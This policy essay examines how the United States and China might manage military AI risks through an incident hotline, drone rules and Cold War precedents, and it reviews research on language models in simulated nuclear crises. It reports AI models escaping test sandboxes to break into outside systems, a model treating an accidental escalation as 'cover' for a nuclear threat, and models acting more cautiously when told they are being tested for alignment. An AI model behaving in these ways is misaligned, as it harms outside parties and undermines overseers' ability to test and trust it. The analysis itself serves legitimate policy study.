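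Kahl proposes that each side give notice of exercises with drone swarms and require a human to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. The notice would be easy to check, but the authorisation rule would be harder to check and would need an exception for guns that defend a ship against an incoming missile. The two governments could add rules on how close a drone may come, what lights it carries, and where it flies if it loses contact with its operator, all of which a crew can check by eye or radar. They could also promise not to seize each other's drones. China may object that such rules make American patrols near its coast easier, but it also flies many drones near Japan and Taiwan and could lose some of them.

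### A cap on frontier AI

In 2026, Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the progress of the most capable models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted Trump and Xi to take up the idea in September.

It does badly on all three tests. Officials disagree about whether they would gain, small secret sites could escape notice, and the United States would give up its lead. At a Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and data is lacking. He thought shared standards and guidelines were more realistic.

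A narrower gap in AI between the two countries could change American calculations. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated, according to China Daily, that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But scores tend to bunch together near the top of a test's range, so the real gap may be wider.

### How an incident channel could work

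The two governments have not said publicly how the AI incident channel would work. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by EconoTimes, thinks that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The proposals made so far are enough to sketch a workable design.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants a hotline for major malfunctions, loss of control over an autonomous system and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Those criteria are too vague for a duty officer who has to decide quickly whether to call. A better trigger for using the hotline would depend on what a system has done, because officials can establish that faster than how intelligent it is. This would also avoid the dispute over "super intelligence".

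| Event | Warning |
|---|---|
| An AI system outside its operator's control has entered a network in the other country | Within an hour of discovery |
| Unexplained AI activity appears on either side's nuclear warning or command network | At once, with a copy to the other side's military |
| Criminals are using one country's model to attack power, water, hospitals or banks in the other | Within an hour of discovery |
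| A laboratory briefly lost control of a model, which reached no outside system | In a regular summary |
| A model failed a safety test but stayed contained | None |

Bessent and He would need staff to send and receive messages around the clock. The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes how each country's centre is open day and night and sends short messages in a fixed format. The American centre, in the State Department, could take on the work. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department already handles AI, so it could run a matching desk.

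The desk would need Xi's permission in advance to acknowledge a message and send a first one. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Limiting the first message to facts would make Xi's approval easier to get. Jiang wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents, which would be useful if the AI system involved belonged to an army. But two lines could carry conflicting accounts, so the desks should send each other copies of their messages.

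**Speed.** A government cannot warn another about an incident its own companies have not reported to it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Al-Sayed observes that some hacking incidents became known only because companies reported themselves, and she thinks a channel would be pointless unless the state regulates AI companies. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, which is far too slow for this purpose. The United States would need a federal rule requiring laboratories to tell the government within minutes or hours of discovering an escape. China could simply order its companies to do so.

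**Disclosure.** Qi Haotian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, would keep the channel's task narrow. Officials should use it to find out whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and leave the question of blame for later. His template has five items:

- the time window
- the sector affected
- how confident the sender is about the source
- signs that somebody is faking the evidence
- what the sender has done to stop the spread

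The sender should add the internet addresses the system is using, so that defenders can block them. It should leave out the model's files and, at first, the details of any unpatched software flaw. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese spies exploit them. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited information, some of it already public. That would let the desks practise on old incidents.

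**False and hostile messages.** An outsider might forge a warning with a cloned voice or a copied format. Kahl proposes that both governments promise never to use AI to imitate each other's messages and agree on ways to verify text and voice. The receiving desk could also call back on a second line and ask for a code. Officers who send a false warning by honest mistake should correct it quickly and face no penalty, or officers will wait until they are certain before sending one.

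A deliberate lie is harder to handle, since a government could disguise an attack as an accident. Suppose China finds an American AI system in its networks and thinks there is an even chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose too that Washington would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and would send a false one to cover 30 per cent of attacks. (All these numbers are invented.) A warning then lowers the chance of an attack from 50 to 25 per cent:

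0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

China can then watch whether the intruder stops within an hour. If intruders stopped that quickly in 80 per cent of the accidents that Washington reports but only 10 per cent of disguised attacks, a stop would lower the chance of a disguised attack to 4 per cent. The receiving side should therefore check a warning before trusting it, and keep defending itself in the meantime.

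The same calculation shows why company reporting matters. If laboratories told the government about half of their accidents in time, Washington could warn of 45 per cent of all accidents, and a warning would lower the chance of an attack only to 40 per cent.

### When a model escapes from a test

American laboratories disclosed several real cases in 2026. Anthropic described four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. EconoTimes reported that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics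 service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

In a hypothetical case, an American laboratory makes the same mistake and its model enters the network of a power company in eastern China. The night might go like this, in Washington time:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The model enters the power company's network |
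| 2:40 | Chinese engineers notice a fast, skilful intruder using American addresses |
| 2:50 | The Chinese desk asks whether the intruder is American; the American desk replies that it does not know yet |
| 3:10 | The laboratory notices and stops the model |
| 3:30 | The laboratory tells the American desk |
| 3:40 | The American desk sends a warning with the addresses and the time the model stopped |
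| 4:00 | The power company confirms that the intruder went quiet at 3:10 |
| 9:00 | The American desk lists the passwords that the model copied |

China knows about the intrusion 50 minutes before the American government does. The two governments must therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings, and "we don't know yet" has to be an acceptable answer. Without a channel, Chinese engineers would see a purposeful attack on the power grid, because a model that treats the network as a test target will attack it in earnest. They might suspect the US military, which has good reason to want access to the Chinese grid in a war.

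In this example, Washington's desk would be admitting that an American company had broken into Chinese infrastructure, and lawyers would advise it to say less. The two governments could agree beforehand that a warning is not an admission of liability.

### What made the Cold War agreements possible

American and Soviet leaders reached three comparable agreements in less than ten years. All three left the size of their forces alone.

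The AI incident channel is meant for messages like the one President Lyndon Johnson sent Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and Johnson used the direct link between the two governments to explain that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were only going to investigate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, had frightened both governments into agreeing on the link in June 1963. It was a teleprinter, which gave translators and leaders time to think.

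The triggers in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents are the best model. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The same applied if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. Negotiators at the SALT talks settled the agreement while they were still arguing about how many missiles each side could keep.

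The American and Soviet navies had their own reasons for the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the *Walker*, had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. By 1972 the Soviet navy had also grown into an ocean-going force, so both sides had many ships at risk. The agreement forbade mock attacks on the other side's ships and specified which signals crews should use, though it set no minimum distance between ships. Officers from the two navies then met regularly to review the year's incidents.

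A deal on AI would lack several of these advantages. Private laboratories, not governments, hold most of the facts about an AI accident. A nuclear detonation is rare and unmistakable, but companies and ministries face computer intrusions every day and often cannot tell who is behind them. A teleprinter was quick enough for incidents involving bombers and ships, but a telephone line would be too slow for the case that worries Jiang, in which two automated cyber defences trigger each other faster than people could intervene.

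The two countries have also never shared a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The escapes that became public in 2026 came from American laboratories, so Chinese officials may see them as an American problem. An escape that damaged both countries would probably do more for the channel than another summit.

Perry World House thinks people often exaggerate the difficulty of writing rules for a fast-moving technology. Armies take years to put new tools into use, so an agreement reached now would still matter for some time. This is a good argument for rules on drones and nuclear networks, but a weaker one for an incident channel, because an experimental model can reach a foreign network on the day it is first tested.

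The AI Dialogue and the channel do share one advantage with the Cold War agreements. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they would not restrain either country's AI, which makes them much easier to accept. Stanciuc reported that American negotiators also kept chip controls out of the September talks on incident alerts. China therefore did not get what it most wanted, but the channel did not have to wait for a deal on chips.

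### What the unofficial talks have produced

Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of their Track 2 dialogue since October 2019. Their most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the first version appeared in August 2024, with nine terms added in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Progress is slow, but the work addresses a real problem. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the two groups "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Much of this work remains to be done. Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and warns that without one, both governments could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

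The talks have also continued when official talks stopped. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes this to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The talks' influence on policy is harder to establish. Many of the ideas in this section came from participants, but neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals by Sisson and Jiang.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than security experts. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, agreed on "red lines" for AI. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do these things. Participants at later meetings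 called for governments to register advanced models and to develop ways to check that developers respect the red lines.

The scientists showed that experts from the two countries can agree on fairly specific dangers. But they could not bind anyone, and their line on cyberattacks already looks fragile after the escapes of 2026. That line would be more useful as a trigger for warnings, with governments requiring developers to report any model that crossed it, even if nobody could yet agree on what should happen to the model.

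### Restraint without a treaty

Governments can also match each other's steps without negotiating a written agreement. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and all of them from its surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The exchange removed thousands of weapons from service faster than a treaty could have, but it included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

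Either government could try this with AI. Trump could publish an order that no American AI system may fire in a peacetime encounter without a human's approval, and invite Xi to do the same. A published order is weak evidence of what an army does, but outsiders would learn more from it than they have from the Shenzhen understanding. Each government could also forbid laboratories to run cyber tests on machines connected to the internet. The ban would protect its own companies as well as foreign ones, so it would not regret the ban if the other government failed to follow.

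Some American laboratories slowed down unilaterally in late 2026, showing that a leading company can survive a temporary pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

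But the pauses slowed progress very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, far less than the length of the delay itself. Smaller-scale research at the company continued. No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced a pause in response. A Chinese developer a few months behind would have more reason to use the time to catch up than to pause, and neither American company asked for a matching step that Beijing could have accepted or refused. The pauses would be a more useful precedent if the companies published exactly what they had stopped, so that others could do the same and outsiders could check.

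### The charge of false comfort

Critics can object that modest deals reassure people without reducing the danger. Al-Sayed argues that a channel between governments could hide the failures of the companies that cause the incidents. Trump could cite the Dialogue as proof that he has dealt with the problem, and legislators who might have passed a reporting law could lose interest.

The objection assumes that governments would otherwise take stronger action. There is little sign that Trump would regulate AI laboratories if the talks with China failed, and Congress can pass a reporting law whether or not a channel exists. The Cold War record is also mildly encouraging. Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the first SALT agreements less than eight months after the agreement on nuclear accidents. Better relations helped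 to produce all of these, so the small deals may not have led to the large ones, but they evidently did not prevent them.

Promises that nobody can check, such as one to spare nuclear command networks, carry the greatest danger of false comfort because they could be broken for years before anyone noticed. Governments can test a communication channel, however, every day. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour, so they would have known very quickly if nobody was at the other end.

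## How would the absence of agreement affect a crisis over Taiwan?

A war over Taiwan would most likely start because a government chose it, and no hotline or rule for drones would prevent that. The absence of agreement matters more when neither government wants to fight but an accident or a false warning makes each think the other has started fighting. Military AI could make such mistakes more common and leave less time to correct them, though it could also prevent some.

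China claims self-governing Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan arms but has usually declined to say whether it would fight to defend the island. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. On 18 October 2026, Taiwan said it had driven away 16 Chinese coast guard, research and fishing vessels. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it drove away 16 Chinese ships involved in 'maritime harassment'* (2026) also reported record numbers of Chinese vessels near the island in recent months.

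### How AI could make a crisis less stable

AI can shorten the time commanders have to decide. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using target-finding software called the Maven Smart System, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave American commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

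When one side can strike faster, the other has less time to decide what to do. If American forces needed an hour to find and hit a mobile Chinese missile launcher, the launcher's commander could leave shelter and wait for instructions. If they needed ten minutes, the commander would have to fire or hide almost at once, and Beijing would have no time to ask Washington what it intended.

Fast warnings can also be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software examines 1,000 movements of ships and aircraft around Taiwan each day and mistakes one in 1,000 for the start of an attack. It will raise about one false alarm a day, while a real attack may never come. Officers will learn to ignore the alarms in quiet times, but in a crisis they will expect an attack and may believe a false alarm. The software may also be least reliable in a crisis, because nobody has data from a war between the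 United States and China to train it on, and a large exercise can look much like the start of an invasion.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An officer can make that judgment only if he is willing to doubt the machine. In 2003, Patriot battery crews trusted their systems and shot down two friendly jets over Iraq.

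A rival may also be unable to tell whether anyone ordered an uncrewed craft to act as it did. A boat that rams a warship may be obeying its commander or a hacker, or it may have a software fault or have lost its radio link. Its owner might need hours to find out which, but the captain of the damaged ship must decide sooner whether more boats are coming.

Better tracking could be the most dangerous change because it threatens the weapons each side relies on for retaliation. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers and an American attack could find and destroy 90 of them, leaving ten. If AI that combined satellite images, radio signals and radar raised the number destroyed to 98, only two would survive, so a modest improvement in tracking would remove four-fifths of the launchers left for retaliation. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, this raises the gain from striking first, so less suspicion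 is enough to start a war. A Chinese leader who feared losing the launchers would have reason to disperse them early or fire on warning, and American officers might read either step as preparation for an attack.

Submarines are harder to find, because software cannot pick out a sound that no sensor has recorded. But Beijing does not know exactly what American sensors record, and Washington could not prove that it is unable to track China's submarines without revealing what its sensors can do. Beijing's fear that its submarines can be tracked could therefore grow faster than the American ability to track them.

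### Acton on shared sensors and command networks

A conventional war could damage nuclear forces even if both sides tried to leave them alone. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, warned that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach "dual-use" command and intelligence systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Many of these systems are in space or far from the likely fighting.

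Acton's main example is American early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile launches. They would reveal a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also help regional missile defences prepare for conventional missiles. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagined Russia attacking the satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles could get past defences in Europe. To Washington, he said, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war". China would have the same motive in a war over Taiwan, when it might fire conventional missiles at American ships and bases in Japan and Guam.

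Acton identified three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The first is ordinary crisis instability, the pressure to use nuclear forces before losing them. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which China blinds a satellite to help its conventional missiles and the United States concludes that a nuclear strike is next. The third is the "damage-limitation window". American commanders might hope to limit the harm from a nuclear war by destroying Chinese missiles before launch and intercepting the rest, and both tasks require working sensors. As the sensors failed, commanders might feel they had to act before they lost the option.

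AI agents could make the second problem worse by planting code in many more warning networks, because the victims could seldom tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. An agent ordered to disable a conventional air-defence network might also follow a connection into a nuclear one without being told to. American models broke into outside systems without orders in 2026.

The mixing of nuclear and conventional systems is much older than AI. Countries put the two kinds of system in the same places during the Cold War, for a variety of reasons, according to a paper for US Strategic Command published by the research firm NSI (2021). No nuclear war followed, which is somewhat reassuring. But Washington and Moscow never fought a conventional war in which one of them attacked the other's satellites, so Acton's argument has not really been tested.

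Acton thinks the United States could reduce the danger on its own, without a treaty, starting by making its military planners consider the risk of escalation. A planner who knew that a Chinese radio station also served nuclear forces could choose another target.

### How AI could steady a crisis

Better machines could prevent some human mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading. AI could also compare satellite images, radar and radio traffic quickly enough to show that a threatening signal appears in only one of them. Good surveillance can reassure a government as well as alarm it, for example by showing that the other side has not loaded its landing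 ships.

Uncrewed craft put fewer people at risk. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing possibly 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if Iran had killed an American crew. A drone can also let the other side shoot first, since it has no crew to protect.

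The advantages of drones depend on how militaries use them. A navy that uses drones to keep its sailors out of danger may send more drones than it would crewed ships, and send them closer to opposing forces. An uncrewed boat also protects only its own side's sailors, and can still kill people on a ship it hits.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Nobody has observed modern AI in a crisis between nuclear powers, so researchers simulate one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the stated intention, and neither side saw the other's choice until it had made its own.

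At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when losing. Threats did little good. After one side took a step at the nuclear level, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The result still suggests that a model that seems cautious when tested without time pressure may behave very differently when time is short.

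The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one and revealing this only to that model. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began when an accident replaced a somewhat smaller step it had chosen. Some models treated their own accidents as opportunities. One reasoned that an accidental escalation, which its rival took to be intentional, might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. A real government told by its rival that an escalation was accidental would have to consider the same possibility.

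A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers, varying the countries and wording and running each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but every model chose use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

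The difference in format probably explains much of the gap. Jensen and colleagues asked models for one decision at a time, with no opponent to respond to. Payne's models played many turns against a rival that kept up the pressure, in a game that tracked territory and ended with a winner. Some were also told that an opportunity might not come again, which encouraged them to act while they could.

The benchmark found that models' answers were inconsistent, which matters more for advisers than the average rate. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same software the same question and get opposite advice. Models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per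 cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since a quarter of a sample of answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese staffs might therefore get different advice from similar models.

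Testing a model in advance may not reveal how it will behave. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model judged every scenario ten times in each of two versions, for 12,800 judgments in total. One version began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut average willingness from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing. It also changed which factor mattered most, from the chance of success for 17 of the models to civilian victims for 12.

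An army that announced its tests in this way could greatly overestimate how cautious a model would be in use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* goes further and argues that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model will make a catastrophically escalatory decision. If so, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed would be useful, but neither government could rely on good test results reported by the other.

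Older experiments with much weaker models had similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, with one model playing all eight. It tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at first, sometimes with sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. Nuclear attacks were rare, except with a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual safety training, where they made up about 7 per cent of actions.

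*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the experiment closest to a real Taiwan crisis, also included people. It put 214 national security experts in 48 teams advising the American president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for a new AI weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

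China's attitude changed what the experts recommended. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, though 48 teams are too few to rule out a small one. This suggests that after an accident, people care most about what the other side intends to do next. The researchers told the players China's attitude, but real officials would have to find it out themselves, which is the main reason to want a communication channel.

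Lamparth and colleagues also had three versions of ChatGPT imitate the teams. The models matched the experts on about half or more of the 21 possible actions, but they imitated people poorly. Their simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the imaginary players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

None of these experiments can show how likely a real government is to escalate. Presidents have to consider allies, generals and voters, and they fear for their own lives and families. No government plans to let a chatbot choose whether to start a nuclear war, and an army would probably adapt a model before using it. Human players also know that nobody will die, so their caution in a game is weak evidence too. The simulations are more useful for finding faults in models that might advise officers, such as inconsistent answers and sensitivity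 to deadlines, which matter if officers follow the advice.

### Do officers follow the machine?

The best evidence on this comes from a simple task. Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to a comparison group of 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each person judged under time pressure whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. After most judgments, an AI or a human analyst offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change the answer.

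In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also paid more attention to how thorough the adviser's testing had been. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

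Training may explain the cadets' advantage, although they also already knew more about AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 each in the United States and China. The least experienced people were slightly inclined to distrust AI. Over-reliance was greatest among those who knew a little about it and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short course before deployment could make officers more confident without making them much better at spotting errors.

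An 8 per cent error rate could lead to several errors in a night, because an officer in a crisis could receive dozens of recommendations. The officer would also be under more stress than a student looking at drawings of wings, and might not have time to check each recommendation. The Shenzhen understanding would offer little protection against these errors, since the officer would still have been involved in the decisions.

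### A collision in the Taiwan Strait

An American uncrewed patrol boat could be following a Chinese destroyer through the Taiwan Strait at night, during a Chinese exercise, when jamming cuts the boat's radio link and it hits the destroyer. Sea drones already come close to Chinese warships. In July 2026 a small Californian company said one of its sea drones had sailed close enough to film a Chinese warship off the Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026).

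The table compares two versions of the night. In one, the two militaries have neither a working channel nor rules for drones. In the other, duty officers must answer calls within 15 minutes, a drone that loses its link must turn away and show a particular light, and neither side may seize the other's craft.

| Time | No channel or rules | Working channel and rules | Does the agreement change this step? |
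|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes before | The boat loses its link and keeps following the destroyer | The boat loses its link, shows the light and turns away | Yes; it may prevent the collision |
| Collision | Burning fuel kills two Chinese sailors | The boat turns too late, and two sailors die | No, once the boats are this close |
| 2 minutes after | The captain sees a second drone and must decide whether to fire | The captain faces the same decision but has seen the light | Slightly |
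| 15 minutes | American officers call and nobody answers | An American officer explains the lost link and says that the other drones are leaving | Yes |
| 1 hour | Chinese ships tow the wreck away, and an American destroyer moves to stop them | China leaves the wreck, and the two sides agree which ships may approach | Yes |
| 2 hours | Each side's software reports that enemy ships are gathering | The software gives the same alert, but officers know why some of the ships are there | Partly |
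| 3 hours | News of the deaths spreads, and many Chinese demand punishment | The same | No |
| 6 hours | Trump and Xi choose their next steps from rival accounts | They have a shared timeline but still disagree about blame | Partly |

In the first few minutes, the rules matter more than the channel, because the captain has to decide about the second drone long before anyone can telephone. Only something visible from the bridge can help at that point. The channel becomes useful later, when commanders are deciding how many ships and aircraft to send. By the third hour, politics may matter more than either. Beijing would dispute the boat's right to be there, Washington would defend it, and a shared timeline would not settle the disagreement.

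The better version also assumes that China answers the American call. China has refused such calls in several past crises to show its anger, and the deaths of two sailors would make it very angry. It also might not believe the explanation, because a lost link would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate ramming. Chinese commanders could check part of the story by watching whether the other drones left.

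If a Chinese drone hit an American ship, the channel would probably work less well. PLA officers would need permission to admit a fault, and since Xi's purge few would want to ask. It is also unclear which line the two sides should use. The military telephone link is the obvious choice, but a collision caused by software might also count as an AI incident, and the governments have not said whether it would.

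### The effect of AI and the effect of no agreement

The collision would be dangerous even with sailors on the patrol boat. Replacing them with software changes who could explain what happened:

| | Working channel and rules | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed boat | The crew by radio, and its commanders by telephone | Only the crew |
| Uncrewed boat | Only its commanders, and the light on the boat | Nobody |

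The lack of an agreement therefore does more harm when the craft is uncrewed. After the 2001 collision off Hainan, the American pilots could describe what they had seen. China did not accept their account, but both sides knew that humans had been flying the aircraft.

An agreement would do much less about AI's other effects. A hotline would not make a Chinese launcher harder to find or a warning system more accurate, and neither government could check the other's promise to slow down its targeting software. Each side would have to reduce these dangers mostly on its own, for example by protecting its launchers better or training officers to question an alert. Some of the risk in the strait comes from armed forces operating close together because their governments disagree about Taiwan, and that risk would exist even without AI or with an agreement in place.

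### Do deterrence and cautious leaders matter more?

Sceptics of agreements can point out that a fatal air collision, missile launches around Taiwan and the shooting down of a balloon did not lead to fighting between China and the United States, even though important communication channels were often not in use at the time. Both governments knew that a war could ruin them. On this view, leaders who fear war will find a way to avoid it even without an agreement, and a hotline will not restrain those who want to fight.

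If Xi decided to invade Taiwan, rules for drones would not stop him. He would care much more about whether the invasion would succeed and what the United States would do. If an American president had to choose between a hotline and a military able to defend the island, the military would probably prevent more wars.

The first half is weaker because the record is short. Payne similarly argues that people have only been able to study crises that ended without nuclear use, so the restraint they observe may be more fragile than it looks. Even if each crisis had a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, ten in a row would all end peacefully about 60 per cent of the time.

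The Cuban missile crisis is a harder test, because both leaders badly wanted to avoid war but did not fully control their forces. On 27 October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. President John F. Kennedy chose not to retaliate, and his caution probably mattered more that day than any agreement could have.

But the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, so neither leader could restrain its crew. On the same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, before others calmed him. Washington had told Moscow beforehand what signals its ships would use, but the submarine's crew apparently never received the message. If the two countries had agreed on signals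 in peacetime, and every captain had learned them before sailing, the crew might not have had to guess what the charges meant.

AI could put more weapons in the submarine's position, out of contact with commanders. A president who changes their mind cannot call back a drone that has lost its communications link, and the drone will do whatever its programmers decided months earlier.

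## Would a race to superintelligence invite a preventive attack?

In a crisis over Taiwan, each side might fear an attack within minutes. A race to superintelligence could create a less immediate fear that the other side will soon be too strong to resist. A government that believed this might launch what strategists call a preventive attack, striking while it still could. Missile strikes on data centers look unlikely as long as both countries have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible, and a government could mistake an accident for sabotage.

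### The reasoning for acting first

The argument that a race could invite a preventive attack starts from the commitment problem: Beijing could not hold a United States with superintelligence to a promise not to dominate China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars over this kind of fear.

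States have also held back from preventive attacks. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's nuclear weapons programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev showed no interest, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

The case for attacking a rival's AI projects rests on four premises:

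- the rival's advantage would be decisive and would last
- the other side can see it coming
- an attack would stop it
- the attacker could bear the retaliation

A simple model combines them. Let *L* be what a state would lose if its rival gained the advantage, *p* the chance that the rival will gain it if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation. Attacking is the better option if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. In the table, *L* is 100 and all the numbers are invented.

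| Action | Chance of success | Cost | Benefit if *p* is 50% | Benefit if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10% | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Open cyberattack | 30% | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Missile strike | 60% | 60 | 30 | 6 |

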